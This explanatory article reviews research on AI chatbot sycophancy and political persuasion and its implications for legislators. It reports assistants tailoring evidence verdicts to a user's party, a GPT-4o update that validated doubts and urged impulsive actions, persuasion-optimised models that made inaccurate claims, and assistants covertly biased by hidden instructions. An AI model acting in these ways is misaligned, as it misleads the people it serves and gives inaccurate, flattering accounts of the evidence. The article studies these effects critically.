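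Politicians easily reveal their views to AI assistants. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often uses Claude for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. He gives it unsorted ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, and repeats this four or five times. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, cites this example and also found that some government guidance advises officials to tell the chatbot whom a briefing is for. Even someone who offers no opinion may reveal one over time. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that two models inferred real users' political views from their past conversations, and that the users tended to rate the inferences as somewhat or very accurate.

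### How training rewards agreement

After training a model on a large body of text, its developer usually has people compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people comparing answers can't check everything, and an answer they already agree with is likely to look better to them. If they favour such answers even slightly, the second model learns to score agreement more highly, and the assistant learns to agree with its users.

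According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models often agreed with a user's preferred answer, and that RLHF could make this worse. Wei and colleagues then found more sycophancy in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, including on political questions where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

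The best-known failure came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

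That is unusually direct evidence, because the developer could see what it had changed. Most of the other evidence is observational, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the fault is in the scoring model, the method that optimises for its scores, or both. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests other causes that may operate alongside human ratings. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it, or continue the conversation in keeping with what the user has said. Better ratings alone might therefore not fix the problem.

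### Telling the assistant one's party

One sentence about the asker can move a model's answers across the political centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 questions that most divided the American parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and rose to 85–93% when the prompt described the asker as a progressive Democrat.

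The shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left on the study's main measure, which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of each party's. This is partly because the answers had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the models were already adjusting their answers to an anonymous asker as if that person were liberal. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time for an anonymous asker and 87% for a progressive. The two researchers acknowledge that a model's account of what an asker wants is weak evidence of how it produces its answers, but their explanation fits the results.

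If this is right, leaving out one's party doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. A Democratic member who left it out would see little change and might wrongly conclude that the assistant wasn't tailoring its answers, while a Republican would probably notice a difference. The questions were multiple-choice and about opinions, though, so the difference may well be smaller when a member pastes in a bill and asks what it would cost.

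Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the user's political group from the user's stated opinion in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models comment on 450 short invented news items, each with evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a first-person opinion, some had both and some had neither. Three AI judges rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

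All 13 models shifted their answers when given a description of the user's group. Most also shifted toward an opinion the user stated, but the models that shifted most in response to one signal generally shifted least in response to the other. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between rightward and leftward shifts was 10.3 points with stated opinions and only 4.6 with group descriptions. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points with group descriptions but moved away from stated opinions, so a test that used only stated opinions would have missed most of its sycophancy.

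Users may also find it harder to notice tailoring to their group. The AI judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts when the prompt said nothing about the user, compared with 28% when it stated the user's opinion and 20% when it described the user's group. Fu and colleagues conclude that answers tailored to a group look more balanced than they are. But their prompt told the models not to mention the user's group, which itself made the tailoring harder to spot. When people rated 100 of the comments, their scores agreed only moderately with the AI judges' scores (a correlation of 0.63), so the general pattern is more reliable than any one model's score.

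Fu and colleagues told five models what political outlook to adopt, as a party might do with its own assistant to prevent this. The instruction changed where the answers started but had almost no effect on how far a user could move them.

### One request, two verdicts

AlgorithmWatch ran a test much closer to parliamentary work. The prompt was written as if by a policy analyst preparing for a hearing of the German parliament's digital affairs committee. Two politicians' offices had emailed the analyst for help with their testimony, and the analyst wanted a reply to each. Every reply had to include an evidence-based assessment that chose between the case for strong AI regulation (A) and the case against it (B), with low, medium or high confidence.

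One email came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices wrote that they wanted to be "evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainties", and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The assistant told Esken's office that A was better supported and Merz's office that B was, both times with medium confidence.

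The two verdicts can't both be right, and someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of party, because the emails also differed in opinion and emphasis. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared that big companies would entrench their power, while Merz's office was worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". A request for evidence didn't prevent these cues, taken together, from affecting the verdict, but the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

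The test was also small, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't name the model or say how often it got this result. It reports that similar changes sometimes made no difference, and that in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a particular assumption.

Chance alone looks like a poor explanation for the reversal. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by recent US presidents as good or bad for the country, without describing the asker. Two set-ups asked on the same day gave opposite verdicts on an action only about 4% of the time. When Vasilyev asked the same set-up twice in a row, the reversal rate ranged from under 1% for the Claude models to almost 4% for Gemini. However, AI regulation may be a closer call than most of those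 actions, which would make chance reversals more likely.

Verdicts that stay stable aren't necessarily neutral. In Vasilyev's study, all five set-ups gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive scores on average and both Trump administrations negative ones. These scores may reflect the evidence, the models' leanings or a shared guess about who was asking, and the study's design can't separate the three.

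### The same argument from another source

An assistant may also judge an argument differently depending on its supposed author. In AlgorithmWatch's second test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to KOF, an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same wording to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was very unlikely to hold this view.

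Michele Loi, who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's report, describes the design in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a paper he revised in October 2026. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rating of 0.72 when no source was named. Naming the foundation lowered the rating by 0.14, and naming the institute raised it by 0.06. This was one of 26 runs, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. In eight of the runs, all seven ratings were identical.

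A bigger problem with the comparison is that in nearly every run, the model gave its ratings one after another in a single conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and may have been reacting to the contrast. An earlier version of the paper said that each rating was given in a new conversation. Loi has corrected this and withdrawn several conclusions, including one about which political side suffered more.

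The published ratings suggest that the model's earlier answers in a conversation affected its later ratings. Three of the Claude runs used the same sources and the same argument, that AI regulation mainly benefits large companies. In the two ordinary runs, the ratings varied by 0.25 and 0.30. In the third, which removed the model's earlier answers before each request, they varied by only 0.03. This is a single run that was unusual in other ways, but it is a good reason not to treat the fall from 0.78 to 0.58 as the size of the source effect.

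Loi's preregistered follow-up, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, is much stronger evidence. It collected 2,976 ratings, each in a separate request. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the two names made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.74), so the model was not just giving CODEPINK lower ratings regardless of the argument. Other current models showed smaller effects on some topics, while GPT-4o showed little effect on any pair tested.

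Doubting an unlikely attribution is reasonable. The Swiss Energy Foundation had not made the case for nuclear power, and a good aide would have questioned the attribution. But it is a mistake to rate the argument lower because of that doubt. Loi separates three questions that the models' explanations tended to mix: whether the source said it, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the argument is good.

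A politician who argues against their own side may suffer politically for it, which can make the argument more believable. Fong found that cues from trusted members of the other party changed more votes than cues from the member's own party. An assistant that marks down an argument because it is unexpected from its source would discount some of the most informative cues legislators receive. The models did not consistently mark such arguments down. In another of Loi's runs, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an argument for looser borrowing limits a higher rating when the source was Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for opposing looser limits.

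People have similar weaknesses. Loi cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless sayings when they thought the sayings came from their own party's politicians. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they biased language models' judgements. An assistant could therefore still judge an argument more fairly than a person would, but its user might wrongly assume that the named source has no effect on its judgement.

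### What agreement is worth

A calculation shows how much a member should trust an assistant that sometimes agrees for the sake of it. Suppose the evidence favours either A or B, and each is equally likely before anyone asks. The assistant answers honestly half the time, and its honest answers are right 80% of the time. Otherwise it repeats whichever answer the asker already leans towards. A member who leans towards A asks and is told "A".

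If A is right, the member hears "A" whenever the assistant echoes and in 80% of its honest answers, so the probability of hearing "A" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If B is right, the member still hears "A" whenever the assistant echoes, but in only 20% of its honest answers, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is right after the member hears "A" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A member who took the answer at face value would be 80% confident in A.

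If the same member hears "B", the assistant cannot have been echoing. The answer must be an honest one, and it keeps its full value of 80%. In general, for an assistant that echoes a share e of the time and is otherwise right with probability r,

P(A is right | a member leaning to A hears "A") = (e + (1 − e)r) / (1 + e)

| How often the assistant echoes | Confidence after hearing agreement | Confidence after hearing disagreement |
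|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter of the time | 68% | 80% |
| Half the time | 60% | 80% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 54% | 80% |
| Always | 50% | It never disagrees |

In the bottom row of the table, the assistant's agreement is no evidence that the member is right. In practice, nobody knows which row applies to a given assistant, subject and asker. The calculation also assumes that the member's lean comes from party or temperament and is no guide to which side is right. A member who already knows the subject should start with a more than 50% chance of being right.

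The problem grows when members on opposite sides ask the same question. Suppose one leans to A and the other to B, and an honest answer would be the same for both. The member whose side that answer supports will hear it confirmed whether the assistant answers honestly or echoes the member's view. The other member gets an echo half the time. So in half of such cases, both enter the committee with apparently neutral support for opposite positions, and each may be 80% confident.

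If the two members compared their conflicting answers, they would see that the answers cancel out. If both had heard "A", the member who leaned toward B could not have heard an echo, so both could trust the answer at the full 80%. Discussion can therefore recover much of the information lost to sycophancy, but only if members reveal what they asked and what they were told, and a member who has just received an answer that helps their case has little reason to do so.

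### What agreeable answers do to people

Batista and Griffiths make a similar argument about evidence. An honest assistant would supply examples drawn from the world as it is, p(d | truth). A sycophantic one supplies examples that fit the user's current idea h\*, drawn from p(d | h\*). A user who takes them for independent evidence becomes more confident in h\*, even if every example is true and the user reasons perfectly. The two researchers also show that

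E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where d₀ is what users knew at the start, d₁ is what the assistant adds, and h is any possible explanation. The E means an average over many users whose starting ideas vary in line with the initial evidence. On average their beliefs don't move towards the truth at all, while individual users grow more certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) analyses the same sort of user, who reasons well but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

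To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Of those who got further examples from ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. People who used a version of the chatbot instructed to flatter them did no worse than those who used the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the tone. An accurate list could mislead a member in the same way if they ask which states have succeeded with a housing policy.

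*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics rather than number puzzles. The experiments covered four political topics, had 3,285 participants and used chatbots instructed to agree with people. According to Batista and Griffiths, participants' attitudes became more extreme, and they felt more certain and thought more highly of themselves. Participants also liked the agreeable chatbots better, and PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about AI "echo chambers". But ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. Conlon and Schwardmann's own results are the best reason to doubt the more pessimistic predictions.

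Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, including investments, forecasts and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the decisions of people who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

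Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which conflicts with the preference that Rathje and colleagues found. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people together because it still told them things they hadn't considered. It also made participants more accurate on questions with a right answer.

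These findings can be reconciled because Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic source with an unbiased one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no source. In the example above, a member who followed the half-echoing assistant would be right 65% of the time, which is worse than 80% but better than guessing. The remaining danger is overconfidence, since the chatbot in the 30 decisions made people more confident, even on questions with no right answer.

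None of these participants were legislators. They had formed their leanings minutes earlier, and had no party or donors to answer to and no past speeches to defend. Legislators may be harder to move towards the middle, and quicker to pick out the arguments for their own side from a mixed answer. But they may also be better than most people at weighing such an answer, since much of their job is hearing out advocates.

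### Loyal staff and neutral machines

Loyal aides also tell members what they want to hear, but the member knows whom the aide works for and, after a few years, roughly how often the aide objects. The member therefore has some idea of which row of the table applies, and takes the warning seriously when a loyal aide finally says that a bill is a mistake.

Loyalty also gives an aide a reason to disagree, because a member who casts an embarrassing vote may lose the next election, and the aide would then lose their job. An AI assistant has no such stake, and because it presents itself as impartial, users are likely to give its agreement more weight than an employee's.

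Getting to know an assistant is also harder, because its supplier can change it at any time. In one month, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services behind the chatbots that shifted their judgements with little or no visible sign on the screen. In one case, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores than usual for five days. A member who had learned in September how far to trust the assistant might have had to relearn it in October.

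### Arguing a case and judging the evidence

Tailored answers are appropriate for much of the work, because politicians are supposed to take sides. The SPD and the CDU have different aims, and a useful assistant should help each pursue its own. An assistant that writes a speech for Esken's office should make the case for regulation, and nobody should complain that Merz's speech reads differently, since both offices had asked for help with their testimony.

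But they had also asked what the evidence most strongly supported, and that answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. A lawyer can make a client's brief as persuasive as possible and still tell the client privately that the case will probably fail. The client needs both, and is poorly served if the private advice only repeats the brief. AlgorithmWatch's prompt requested both kinds of help in one reply, as many busy offices probably would, and the model included advocacy in the section labelled as an assessment.

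Many questions fall in between, such as "Should I support this bill?", which depends on both what the member wants and what the bill would do. An assistant can properly recommend the bill to a member who cares most about rents and advise against it to one who cares most about the deficit, if it states the reason and gives both the same estimates of the bill's effects on rents and the deficit. If the estimates change with the asker's party, the assistant has tailored its answer too much. Facts about the asker, such as their district, can still matter where they change the question, since a bill may affect two districts differently.

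Matthews and Stimson thought members looked for knowledgeable colleagues who shared their outlook. An assistant that takes its outlook from the member's question offers much less than such a colleague, even if it can do this on every subject and its answers are better written. The colleague held that outlook before the member asked, and may have changed their mind about this particular bill after studying it. The colleague's support is informative because they could have opposed the bill.

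## How far a conversation with an assistant can move a view on policy

A sycophantic assistant adopts the member's position. An assistant can also start with its own position, either because someone told it to argue for one or because its training or instructions give it a lean that the user doesn't know about. Even an assistant that only answers questions may change a member's mind by supplying facts. Researchers have tested these effects on the public and found them large enough to take seriously. How much they would carry over to a legislature probably depends on whether the member already had a view on the bill.

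### Assistants told to persuade

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). British adults discussed a political statement with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position. The study covered 707 issues and more than 91,000 conversations. It reported nearly 77,000 participants across three experiments, but that figure predates a February 2026 correction to the sample size.

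Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then calculated

effect = average rating after the conversation − average rating in a control group that had no persuasive conversation

Conversations that lasted about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points. This is not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy.

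Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o also moved people's views, by 6.1 points in the accepted version of the paper, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. A member is more likely to read an assistant's arguments in an aide's memo than to debate with it for nine minutes, and on these figures the memo would have about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

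Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size.

The researchers also deliberately made models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn the assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Anyone can download a small open model like this, and many run on a laptop.

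Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common public worry, added only 0.4 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques from the persuasion literature, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, shifted views less than the plain instruction.

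### More claims, and more false ones

Because the facts instruction succeeded, the researchers examined claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts instruction and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

This version of GPT-4o was also less accurate under the facts instruction, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Across all the models, 81% of 466,769 claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per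 conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes presumably runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

The evidence linking claim density to persuasion is uncertain. Across the eight kinds of instruction, the correlation between them was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The study did not randomly assign the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change an answer's tone and structure. Fact-checking can also miss misleading arguments. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead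 by omission."

A later comparison of seven models casts more doubt on whether telling a model to use facts always makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same facts instruction in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Overall, the instruction did no better than a plain request to persuade in the first experiment, and it reduced the share of people whom GPT-4.1 brought to its side from 17 percentage points to 13.

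These percentages are shares of people on each side, unlike the 9.4 points above. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and a human advocate in a short video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The researchers estimated an effect of 5.9 points for a campaign advert by adjusting a result from an earlier study. The comparison was uneven because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns.

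Claude models ranked as the most persuasive and Grok as the least. Grok's last place is uncertain in the first experiment, where Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost level on immigration and Grok was slightly ahead on one of the two minimum wage measures. All seven models are now more than a year old. None of the chatbots in the first experiment refused to argue its assigned position, which matters to anyone hoping that suppliers would prevent this sort of use.

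### Presidents and psychedelics

People are harder to persuade when they have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the main candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

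In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the shift at two to three points on a 0–100 scale. About a third of it lasted a month. In the researchers' similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. This may be because most Americans had spent nearly a decade forming an opinion of Trump, and few can have given psychedelics as much thought.

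The chatbots were told to stick to facts, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. An assistant could therefore give members of different parties arguments of unequal quality without anyone intending it.

### Does the conversation itself matter?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailoring and dialogue added almost nothing to the persuasive effect of a generic argument. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic argument, and others read one written for them personally. A third group had a six-turn debate with the model, and a fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own reasons to reconsider.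 Every version moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the rest.

Argyle and colleagues' results on tailoring are consistent with the Science study, which found a gain of only 0.4 points, because their experiments could only detect differences of about two points or more. Their results on dialogue conflict with it, since they should have been able to detect the roughly three extra points that the Science study attributed to conversation.

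The two results could both be right. Argyle and colleagues designed their messages to differ in form while making arguments of similar content and quality. If a conversation persuades mainly by letting the assistant make more arguments, it should lose its advantage when the other messages make similar ones. The studies also used different models, countries and topics, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is correct, a long one-sided memo could be about as persuasive as a chat.

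### Against champion debaters

Legislators regularly hear from professional advocates, so comparing AI assistants with skilled people is more useful than comparing them with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader held text conversations with members of the public about British policies. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

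The AI beat every group, leading the debaters by 4.6 to 6 points, depending on how the researchers pooled the data. They then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before a reply | Effect on agreement |
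|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under a second | About 14 points |

The limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. They also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion across the groups of people and AI systems. But the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI with only four or five claims, judging by the reported increase in their claims after coaching. The number of claims probably explains part of the difference in persuasion, and the debaters probably also did something better than the AI. Because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

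Participants who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is more worrying than the first result for anyone who relies on a member's judgement to filter out errors.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

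### When the assistant leans without being told to persuade

A member who asks a public chatbot about a bill is more likely to encounter a subtle political bias than a system instructed to win an argument. Such bias is hard to study because researchers who want to know its direction usually have to create it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative, including on the topics under discussion. The 299 Democrats and Republicans who took part thought they were just using an AI model to learn about a subject.

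One task resembled a legislator's work more closely than the tasks in the persuasion studies did. Each participant played a city mayor and divided spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a draft to the assistant, discussed its feedback and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education by 5.7% of the total and raised veterans' services by 5.5%. Republicans who used the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6% and raised education by 5%.

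In the other task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four-fifths opened with some version of "What is it?", as a member might with an unfamiliar bill. The assistant's lean still affected their opinions in most comparisons, including among people who had known nothing about the subject.

The biased assistants differed from the neutral one in what they emphasized, but not noticeably in their rhetorical techniques, and an aide checking their facts would have found little to correct. The conservative version focused on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal version on vulnerable residents and a fairer society.

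Only 54% of people with a biased assistant noticed the bias, and noticing it didn't measurably reduce its influence on them. The sample was too small to rule out some reduction, and people may have judged the assistant biased partly because of how the conversation went.

On subjects that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction, as far as the liberal version did. This is the experiment's only possible sign of a bias that nobody had asked for. Participants may instead have viewed the subjects more favorably because they had been explained.

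### Writing with an assistant

Assistants can also influence the people who write with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media was good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to argue for that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

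In a study of 2,582 people, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI assistant that suggested ways to complete sentences affected people's views on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's, and most were unaware of any bias. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had more effect than reading finished arguments, and warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The researchers attribute the shift to people's tendency to come to believe arguments they write themselves.

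Using an assistant to draft letters and speeches may be more likely to affect votes than is assumed. A member who accepts an assistant's wording for a speech on sentencing may come away with a slightly different view of sentencing. If the press secretary writes the speech with the assistant, the press secretary's view might change instead, which is less likely to affect the member's vote.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in a heated political argument. The suggestions improved the conversation for the other person and made both sides more willing to let opponents speak, without changing either side's policy positions.

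Warning people that an assistant is biased can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and it persuaded them less when it had been portrayed as politically biased. But the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists and not to fabricate evidence, so distrust made people less likely to correct their misconceptions. A member who dismisses everything from an assistant linked to the other party would also miss valid corrections.

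### Assistants that only inform

The evidence on ordinary factual questions is fairly reassuring. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two political subjects using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. The chatbot users took roughly 18 minutes, compared with roughly 20 for the search engine users.

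The researchers found no difference in learning between people who used a chatbot and people who used search, but they couldn't rule one out. The estimated benefit of doing research was 0.26 on their scale, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends well outside that range, so chatbots could be somewhat worse than search or noticeably better.

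Research also moved participants' opinions in a progressive direction, by about the same amount whichever tool they used. That bears on the neutral assistant in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. A shift after using an assistant isn't proof that the assistant is biased, because people may move just as far after reading ordinary web pages on the same subject. (The web pages could be biased too, of course.)

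In a follow-up with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to what participants believed. The main measure was whether people could tell true statements from false ones, rather than whether they supported a policy, so the result does not necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments. The persuasive version also argued for a randomly chosen side, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

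A member probably loses little by asking a chatbot instead of a search engine about a well-covered subject such as immigration. The comparison with search engines is less informative when hardly anyone has written about a bill, or when the member would otherwise have asked a knowledgeable colleague.

### From volunteers to legislators

None of these experiments recruited sitting politicians. Most of the participants were paid volunteers on survey sites, so applying the results to legislators means working out how a member's situation differs from theirs.

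The biggest difference is the kind of conversation. The 9.4-point figure came from assistants instructed to persuade. A member who asks a public chatbot to summarise a bill is more like the participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study, or those in Fisher and colleagues' study if the assistant leans to one side. The larger figures apply when someone, such as a party or lobby group, has set up the assistant to argue for a position.

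Members also have firmer views than most people, which seems to make them harder to persuade, since chatbots moved opinions of Trump less than opinions on psychedelics. But firm views don't protect them completely. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the election chatbots moved even people with strong partisan identities, and participants in Fisher and colleagues' study changed their budgets in ways that went against their party's usual priorities. Unlike members, however, these participants and those in the sycophancy experiments had no donors to answer to or past speeches to defend.

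A member who knows the subject should be harder to persuade. The comparison with human experts offers some support, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7 among less-informed ones. The difference is modest and concerns the AI's lead, not its whole effect. But the better-informed participants were well informed only by the standards of the general public. Someone who has sat on the agriculture committee for ten years knows far more about farm subsidies than anyone likely to have been in the study, and can recognise a bad figure.

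The same member may know nothing about the next bill. In a session as rushed as the one in Kansas, few members can have settled views on most of the bills they vote on. These bills resemble the obscure topics in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, where asking a slanted assistant a few questions was enough to change people's opinions.

A simple calculation shows why this matters more than the average effect. Suppose a member votes yes if their support for a bill is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an assistant raises that support by δ points. Only members who start within δ points below the line will switch, so

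share who switch from no to yes = F(50) − F(50 − δ)

where F(x) is the share of members whose support is x or less. On a partisan tax bill, most members are near one end of the scale or the other. If 4% of them are between 40 and 50, a shift of 10 points changes the votes of at most 4% of members. On an obscure licensing bill, perhaps 30% are in that range, and the same shift changes the votes of 30%. These percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that everyone consults the assistant and moves equally far. In reality people with no settled view probably move further as well, which would widen the difference.

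Under strict party discipline, a member who changes their mind may still vote with the party, so the change would have to show up in an amendment or at the party meeting. Where members are freer, as in the US Congress, party pressure is probably weakest on minor bills, where members are also most likely to have no view.

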